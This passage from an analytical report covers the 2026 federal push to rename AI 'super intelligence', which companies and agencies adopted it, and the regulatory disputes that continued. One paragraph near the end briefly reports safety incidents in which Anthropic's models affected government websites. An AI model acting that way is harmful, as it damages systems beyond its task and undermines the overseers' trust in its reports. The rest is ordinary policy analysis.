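| Used the term mainly when addressing the government | NVIDIA | Announcement at a White House summit; no "super intelligence" in the summary of its November model release |
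| No sign of a change | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Amazon, Apple, AMD, Scale AI | Old names kept; OpenAI and Meta leaders still use "superintelligence" in the technical sense |

The boundaries between the rows are rough. Nadella and Dell wrote under their own names, so the second row would be empty if it included only formal company documents such as annual reports. NVIDIA's press release was a formal document, but the company issued it for a White House event.

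Eight of the 13 companies in the table show no sign of a change. The share across the industry is probably much higher, since nobody wrote articles about the many software firms that did nothing. Dell and Salesforce are in the table because their chief executives used the term. Signing the accord made little difference, as four of the six signatories (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) are in the bottom row.

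### Firms with "AI" in their names

Companies with "AI" in their names have the most obvious reason to consider a change, but also the most to lose, because they would have to teach customers to search for a new name and a later president could quickly drop the term. Scale AI, Character AI and Resolve AI declined to comment on the rebranding in October, as did OpenAI.

Guy Zidkia, the founder of mylo AI, told Giella that the new term recognised the direction of a technological revolution already under way rather than creating one. This is about as warm a welcome as the name has had from such a firm, though Zidkia's company still had "AI" in its own name. He also defined superintelligence as intelligence that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field, so he was welcoming the technical term more than the government's name for AI.

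Many AI firms use web addresses ending in .ai, a suffix that belongs to the Caribbean island of Anguilla, whose government earned about $32 million from it in 2023. The equivalent for SI is .si, which belongs to Slovenia. A rush for .si addresses is poor evidence that companies are changing their names, because one speculator can register dozens of them hoping to resell them. An established firm moving its main website to a .si address would be stronger evidence.

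### How far the government kept to its own rule

The September order has no deadline for switching to the new term. *Inside the Suits* concludes that an agency whose page still says "AI" has not broken the rule, and that checking such pages shows how quickly agencies are switching, not whether they are complying. This is right about old pages, though a new press release with the old term would be harder to excuse.

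The White House was inconsistent at first. Its fact sheet for the order applied the new name to earlier policies, referring to a "National Super Intelligence Policy Framework" from March 2026 and to the Biden administration's "SI policies", but did not rename "America's AI Action Plan". A 4 October release about an international statement on science used "super intelligence" or "SI" seven times and "AI" not at all, while the home page still used only the old term. On the day of the "enemy" post, Axios found that the White House was still using "AI", according to Raw Story's *Trump's rebrand escapade hits 'enemy' speedbump within the White House* (2026).

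Giella found that by 6 December officials were mostly complying, but some of the largest departments were using both terms. On one web page, the State Department calls Pax Silica, its programme to strengthen the global AI supply chain, its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence", then uses "AI" four times.

The Department of Energy used the new term when it announced another round of Genesis Mission awards, but six of the 12 Office of Science projects on its list have "AI" in their names, including AI-extended Interfacial Separations (AXIS). The research teams probably chose these names themselves. Changing them would make the department's records harder to match with the scientists' papers, so keeping them seems more practical than defiant.

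New bodies can use the new name from the start. The Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force has issued guidance on corporate compliance. Giella says Clayton leads the task force, but may have confused it with the Super Intelligence Force.

### The Pentagon's new office

The Pentagon made the largest change on 13 November, when it renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office, with a new logo and social media accounts. The office also moved its website from AI.mil to SI.mil. According to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), the department described the change as a move away from "legacy artificial intelligence" and said it aimed for an "SI-First" military. The office's head, Cameron Stanley, said it had "moved beyond experimental prototypes".

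The office's existing programmes, requests for bids and partnerships would continue without interruption, and staff would update systems and headquarters over the following weeks. The new name is narrower because it leaves out "digital", although the office still supports the War Data Platform as well as AI tools. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts called the term more aspirational than accurate.

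Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that in late November the leadership page of the office's new website listed only Stanley and his deputy, Andy Mapes. Earlier versions had named more officials. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was in charge of the Maven Smart System, the Palantir-built software that the military uses for command and for combining intelligence. An anonymous source told Vincent that the previous director, Colonel Molly Solsbury, had left the post and that several other senior jobs were unfilled.

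Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official who now runs an AI start-up, called reorganising normal but said that "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail". The office redesigned its site because of the new name, but it could have kept the list of officials, and may have removed it partly because of the vacancies. For a company trying to do business with the office, the missing names were probably a bigger nuisance than the change from AI to SI.

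### The definition due on 28 November

The 60-day deadline for Kratsios to submit draft legislation defining SI passed on 28 November. By 6 December there was no public sign that he had done so. He may have submitted it privately, because the order required him to send the draft to the president but did not require its publication. When Giella explained the government's meaning on 6 December, she used the order's definition, which was borrowed from the existing law on artificial intelligence, so in practice SI still meant what AI had meant in September.

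A draft would also face a less friendly Congress. Democrats won the midterm elections and will take control in January. Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, wrote on 1 December that Congress would no longer use "SI" for artificial intelligence, except for a frontier language model "close to" or past the "high bar of super intelligence." That exception is close to the technical sense, so he was objecting more to the government's meaning than to the words. He cannot guarantee that other members will do the same, but a new statutory definition would need their votes.

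The bills members were drafting in early December support his prediction. Hashim and colleagues describe three proposals for regulating frontier models and consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. One of its three sponsors, Celeste Maloy, is a Republican, and the draft's title still used "AI" about nine weeks after the president told agencies to drop the term.

California had already refused. On 30 September, the day after Trump signed his order, Governor Gavin Newsom signed one telling state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government". Many of the companies in the table are headquartered in California, and if they adopted the federal term, they would have to use a different one with their own state government.

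### Trump's campaign beyond the agencies

Trump kept widening his demands. On 27 October he asked on Truth Social when The Wall Street Journal would switch to SI, and promised to ban the old term "in all relevant documents, and everything else". Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump Announces Plan To Ban 'Artificial Intelligence' Term In Federal Documents* (2026) took this to mean federal documents, which the September order already covered. "Everything else" suggests a broader ban, but Trump did not mention a new order or law to put it into effect.

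He was less insistent about the name in person than in his posts. In an interview with the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, broadcast on 8 November, he said that Xi Jinping was "all in to SI, as I call it". As that phrasing implied, the name was still largely his own at that point. The interviewer said "AI" throughout.

On 28 November, the day the definition was due, Trump attacked the Fox News presenter Shannon Bream for making a programme about the technology under its old name. Raw Story's *Trump unloads on Fox News host in bizarre meltdown over two words* (2026) quotes him as complaining, "She says, 'Artificial,' over and over again." *Confused Trump Tells Fox Host Feds Are Watching Her Words* (Ornedo, 2026) reports that he told her the SEC was watching her use of the term, though the SEC has no authority over a news presenter's vocabulary.

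The next day *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reported that Trump intended to make the term compulsory nationwide. He had no obvious way to do it. *Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ is ‘the enemy’* (Stanciuc, 2026) had already pointed out in October that the courts limit how far a government can press companies and the media. A general rule about what private citizens call a technology would very probably violate the First Amendment.

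Charles (2026) reports in *Trump Demands 'Super Intelligence' Mandate* that some presenters at Fox News, usually a friendly network for Trump, said they would keep using the old term. These presenters depend on Republican viewers and on access to the administration, but still felt able to refuse publicly. A chipmaker waiting for an export licence might not feel able to, because officials can delay a licence more easily than they can silence a presenter.

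### What the public thought of the name

No independent pollster seems to have asked the public or software customers about the new name. Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) describes the change as backed by Trump's social media polls, but those reached mainly his own followers. Pollsters focused more on what the government should do about the technology. In a poll for Transformer, the newsletter that Hashim edits, voters wanted the next president to support a slowdown in AI. That is hard to reconcile with the enthusiasm Trump hoped the name would express, but voters can favour a slowdown without having an opinion on the name.

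The evidence of confusion over the name is stronger than the evidence of approval or dislike. Giella explains that the industry usually writes "superintelligence" as one word and Trump writes it as two, but she also reports that the order told agencies to use the one-word "superintelligence". In the same week, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a pause in advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. A voter who had learned the word from SI.gov could easily confuse these two separate demands.

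Trump was still arguing for the name on Friday 4 December. "It's not artificial, it's super," he said, adding that it might sometimes be "too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that". He said people were already calling it super intelligence.

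## What the companies stood to gain or lose in Washington

The September order let companies keep saying "AI", yet Huang, Musk, Benioff and Nadella all adopted the president's term within two weeks. Critics accused them of flattery. Others thought the industry and the White House both wanted to avoid an unpopular label.

The executives said little about their reasons. Musk called the new name better, Bezos liked it, Nadella thought it as good as any other, and Benioff gave no reason. Huang made the most visible effort to use the name. When he said "AI" once during a panel discussion at the White House, he corrected himself and added, "I am going to get good at this" (Lawler, 2026, *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*). On 14 October he defended the term and Trump's reasons for it in a Bloomberg interview (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as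 ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*).

### The charge of flattery

Heer is right that no legal or moral duty requires anyone to give up the term "artificial intelligence", but he is wrong to infer from this that an executive who does so must be trying to appease the administration. Companies often change their vocabulary voluntarily for other reasons, such as to match a customer's.

Siegler, who puts more of the blame on Trump, counts the use of the term as the latest in a series of favours from technology firms. The firms had already helped to pay for the president's inauguration and a new White House ballroom, and executives had attended the premiere of a documentary about his wife. On this view, executives might use the term because they fear losing Trump's favour, even if they don't admire him.

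The companies most exposed to the government were not consistently the keenest to adopt the term, which suggests that fear was not the main reason. NVIDIA depends on export licences, and Huang was the term's most persistent user. But AMD needs the same licences, Google and Amazon sell cloud computing to the Pentagon, and none of the three renamed anything. Salesforce, which needs no chip licences, made the most conspicuous change.

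The best evidence of motive comes from company representatives who spoke to Lawler without going on the record. Some said their companies generally supported the new name and planned to use "SI" with the president and the federal government. Others did not expect it to catch on elsewhere. Companies that use "SI" only with the government are probably doing so to be polite.

Companies may also use the term simply to win government contracts. Agencies increasingly write "SI" in their requests for bids, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, for example, asked companies to build "SI-powered" surveillance for detention facilities. A bidder would naturally repeat the buyer's term, regardless of its opinion of the president.

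### A shared interest in a new label

Lawler instead attributes the new label to fear among leaders in Washington and Silicon Valley that a public backlash against AI and data centres would slow the technology down. In Lawler's account, the label was part of a wider effort to change how the public saw AI. Huang had begun calling data centres "super intelligence factories" while many towns were trying to keep them out. Siegler similarly writes that the industry's own talking points had "poisoned" the AI brand. An executive could have wanted both to please Trump and to improve the technology's image.

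In October Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, cited a recent poll in which most Americans saw AI as bad for society. But there was little reason to think that a new name would reduce the backlash. Lawler reports that when YouGov, an independent pollster, asked the public in the week of the order, 53% considered "artificial intelligence" the better term and 9% preferred "super intelligence". The gap might narrow with time, since people tend to favour a familiar name over one that is a week old.

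The companies' behaviour fits this explanation only in part. OpenAI, Google and Amazon sell directly to the public and need enormous data centres, so they had much to gain from a better-liked label, but they did not adopt this one. Meta is a mixed case because Zuckerberg used the term on the company's third-quarter earnings call, as Hendrix notes, but had been using "superintelligence" in Meta's branding since 2025. A company that used "SI" only in meetings with officials would do nothing to change public opinion.

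The name came from Trump's own taste. Hendrix traces it to July 2025, when Trump said he "can't stand" the word "artificial". Trump tried out "supreme intelligence" that December. The industry may have welcomed the new name, but there is no sign that it asked for one.

### Marketing and sincere agreement

Ordinary marketing explains Salesforce's move better than it explains the other companies' moves, because Salesforce often renames products and the change got it a lot of free publicity. But a company that renames something for its customers' benefit would normally keep using the new term with them, and by December Benioff was talking about "AI products" again.

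An executive who sincerely thought the name fitted might have used it before the president did. There is no sign that Huang, Benioff or Nadella called ordinary AI "super intelligence" before September 2026, although Trump had complained publicly about the word "artificial" for over a year. It is more plausible that Musk was sincere, since he has quarrelled openly with Trump and used the new term in a casual post before anyone asked him to rename his company.

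The evidence fits an easy courtesy to a powerful customer and regulator better than it fits panic or conviction. How much each company might gain from that courtesy depends on what the government could do for that company.

### What the government could grant or withhold

NVIDIA depended most directly on officials' decisions, because it needs licences from the Commerce Department to sell advanced chips to China. In April 2025 the administration halted sales of the H20, a chip NVIDIA had designed to comply with US limits, then reversed the decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. NVIDIA took a $4.5 billion charge because of the halt.

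In January 2026, after months of lobbying by Huang, the government began to consider exports of the more powerful H200 case by case, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). House committee figures in Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) show that the government approved exports of 879,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship. Almost 580,000 of the approved chips were NVIDIA's, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Political Wire's *Officials Approved Sale of 580,000 Nvidia Chips to China* (2026).

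Those approvals cannot have been a reward for using the new name, because Trump did not announce it until September. The government also had a financial reason to grant them, whatever NVIDIA called its products. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and under the arrangement the Treasury collects a 25% tariff on those that enter the United States on their way to China.

Salesforce and Microsoft sell software to federal agencies. In January 2026 the Army awarded Salesforce a contract worth up to $5.6 billion over ten years. In December 2022 the Pentagon awarded Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle a shared cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. Microsoft also agreed in September 2025 to discounts that the government's purchasing agency expected would save about $3 billion in the first year. Agencies place orders under the contracts one at a time and can order much less than the maximum, which gives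 officials a quiet way to favour or neglect a supplier.

The law limits how far officials can go. An agency has to judge bids by the criteria it published, and a losing bidder can protest to the Government Accountability Office, a congressional agency. The Supreme Court held in 1996 that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing their contracts in retaliation for speech on matters of public concern. But a company would struggle to prove that an official had delayed an order because of the words the company used.

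The federal government both buys from Musk's companies and regulates them. In April 2025 the Space Force assigned SpaceX 28 national-security launches worth about $5.9 billion. The Federal Aviation Administration licenses the company's rockets, and the Federal Communications Commission decides which radio frequencies its Starlink satellites may use. In July 2025 xAI won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million from the office now called the Super Intelligence Office. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI won contracts with the same ceiling.

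Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts when the two men fell out in June 2025. The Wall Street Journal later reported that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and found most of them too important to end. Because the government and SpaceX depend on each other, Musk had less reason than most contractors to worry about which name he used for AI.

All the large AI companies wanted faster permits for data centres. Trump's July 2025 order offered federal help to projects that cost at least $500 million or need more than 100 megawatts of new power. It also let officials add other projects at their discretion, which could benefit a favoured company. But local governments control zoning and states issue many of the environmental permits, so federal help alone could not get a project approved if the town opposed it.

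The companies also wanted Congress to override state AI laws, which lawyers call pre-emption. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to fight such laws. In June 2026 the White House offered to support online-safety measures, including age checks, in exchange for pre-emption (Stan, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, 2026). That month two House members, one from each party, drafted a three-year version (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The states kept passing laws (ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026). Pre-emption would be a poor reward for loyalty, because a company that still said "AI" would benefit as much as one that said "SI".

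The administration had already punished an AI company in February 2026, when Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to drop its limits on how the Pentagon could use its models. Anthropic went to court. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that by June, executives who had backed Trump's promise of deregulation were calling his case-by-case crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed. Executives therefore had good reason to stay on friendly terms with the White House, but the known cases of punishment were about policy and, in Musk's case, a personal quarrel.

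### Decisions after the name changed

Several federal actions between October and early December helped or hurt companies on both sides of the naming question:

- In early October Trump gave Musk and other technology executives national science medals. Siegler mentions the medal right after Musk's praise for the name, but offers no evidence that one led to the other.
- By 24 October the FTC was developing an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which had adopted the term. Curi does not connect it to the name.
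- On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its rules on chip exports, which hurt NVIDIA, a company that had used the term, and AMD, which had not.
- Around 20 November Treasury Secretary Bessent said that older NVIDIA chips needed no further restrictions on sale to China, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). This helped NVIDIA, but it was a statement of opinion, not a licence.
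- The Super Intelligence Force's year-end deadline for hiring safety auditors applied equally to Musk's company, which had promised to adopt the name, and to those that had kept "AI".

None of the reports on these actions gives the name as a reason. One other explanation for the export rule is that the department wanted to stop Chinese companies from getting round the limits by renting computing power in other countries, according to Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology*. Foreign data centres that serve customers in China, Russia, Iran or Cuba now have to identify who is using the chips. The rule also adds licensing requirements for sales to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

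The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), linked the rule to Huang's resignation as NVIDIA's chief executive the week before. He resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who had once run Megaspeed, a Singapore firm suspected of diverting NVIDIA's chips to China. The Journal also called the rule "long-awaited", so the scandal may have affected its timing more than its content.

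NVIDIA's experience suggests that using the name gave a company little protection. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had promoted the term more than any other chief executive, and the government still tightened the rules on NVIDIA's exports five weeks after the company's pledge to American science. It's impossible to know whether the rule would have been harsher without Huang's efforts. Trump remained friendly towards him, saying that a push for his return "isn't a bad idea" (Combs, *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule*, 2026). Officials also disagreed among themselves about NVIDIA's foreign sales (Hindustan Times, *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China*, 2026), so pleasing the president did not guarantee a favourable decision from a department.

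The Chinese government may have cost NVIDIA more than the U.S. government did, and using Trump's term for AI could not help the company with China. On 17 November, NVIDIA's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the latest quarter but was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason. AsiaOne reports that China had restricted imports of the H200 and that about 600,000 of the chips were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Chinese approval.

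Officials were angry with Anthropic for reasons that also had nothing to do with the name, and using "SI" would probably not have appeased them. Amodei had attended the September lunch without disclosing safety incidents in which Anthropic's models affected government websites. The company told officials about the incidents on 8 October and published a blog post the following evening. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. Anthropic said it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies once its reviews were complete.

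The effect on contracts is harder to judge, because agencies rarely explain why they ordered less from a supplier. There is no sign that Salesforce, Microsoft or SpaceX won or lost a contract over the name.

### The "Gulf of America" precedent

Within a week of the January 2025 order renaming the Gulf of Mexico, Google announced that it would adopt the change. In February its maps began to show "Gulf of America" to users in the United States, while users in Mexico still saw the old name and people elsewhere saw both. One of Lawler's sources compared the new name for AI to the Gulf's renaming and said that many oil executives, though not all, had adopted "Gulf of America" inside and outside their companies.

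The Associated Press sued after it lost White House access for keeping the old name, and in April 2025 a federal judge ordered the White House to restore that access. In June an appeals court suspended most of the order while the case continued, which let the White House keep excluding the AP from small spaces such as the Oval Office.

In both episodes, Trump changed the government's vocabulary and private firms followed without being legally required to. Google showed different names to users in different countries, much as some AI companies planned to say "SI" to officials and "AI" to everyone else. Following Washington could also put a company in conflict with another government. Mexico sued Google over its maps, and California told its own agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

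But Google had a better excuse than Benioff. It has long followed official government sources for place names, and the Interior Department had changed the federal database. Software companies have no comparable database for naming their products. A map also needs some name for a body of water, whereas Microsoft can sell Copilot for years without choosing between "AI" and "SI".

The comparison fails most clearly on punishment. The White House controls who enters the Oval Office and openly said why it was excluding the Associated Press. No AI company is known to have lost a contract, licence or meeting for using the old name, even though OpenAI, Google and Anthropic kept using it. The Gulf episode could make an executive's caution reasonable, but it doesn't show that caution was necessary.

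### Policy disputes that continued

The new name did not bring the industry and the administration closer on regulation. On 30 November Amodei published a second essay calling for federal law. VandeHei and Allen (2026) summarise his proposals in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. Congress would require risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators working inside the laboratories. Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and the government could block training or releases. Amodei wrote that the only way to ensure universal compliance "is to mandate it in law". This directly challenged the self-regulation Trump had praised two months earlier, after Amodei signed the voluntary accord.

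Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established firms want because their smaller rivals can't afford to follow them. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while companies that make many small custom models cannot. Fixed costs do weigh more heavily on small firms. But according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, the proposals apply to frontier companies, so a well-drafted law could leave most small models out. Exempting small models would answer Sacks's objection, but it would not address another concern that VandeHei and Allen attribute to safety advocates, who also worry about small models that anyone can download and modify.

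Sacks had taken the same position in September. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said the fears were "becoming a panic". Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that he preferred product liability to a system of government approval. Under product liability, a company pays for harm after its product has caused it. This gives the company a reason to be careful, but works less well for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. Amodei's plan would let the government act before the harm occurred.

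Terry reports that the proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. Other laboratories still wanted some kind of limits. On the same day, Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on how far superintelligence may outstrip people, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control. That week Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, said that "there is no path forward without regulation". Nadella had adopted Trump's word seven weeks earlier, and Musk had adopted it and supported the direction of Amodei's first essay in September. Their choice of name therefore did not reliably indicate their views on regulation.

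Politicians also used the new term against the industry. In October Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Amodei that "your instinct is to wreak havoc on the public SI discourse", as Curi reports.

It was also unsettled whether federal law would override state AI laws. Anthropic had opposed overriding them unless strict federal rules took their place, but it then proposed a safety bill that would do so. One of its policy officials later walked back parts of the proposal, and Curi writes that this added to the distrust in Washington. In late November the privacy group EPIC was still arguing that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). VandeHei and Allen counted eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay without a new federal law.
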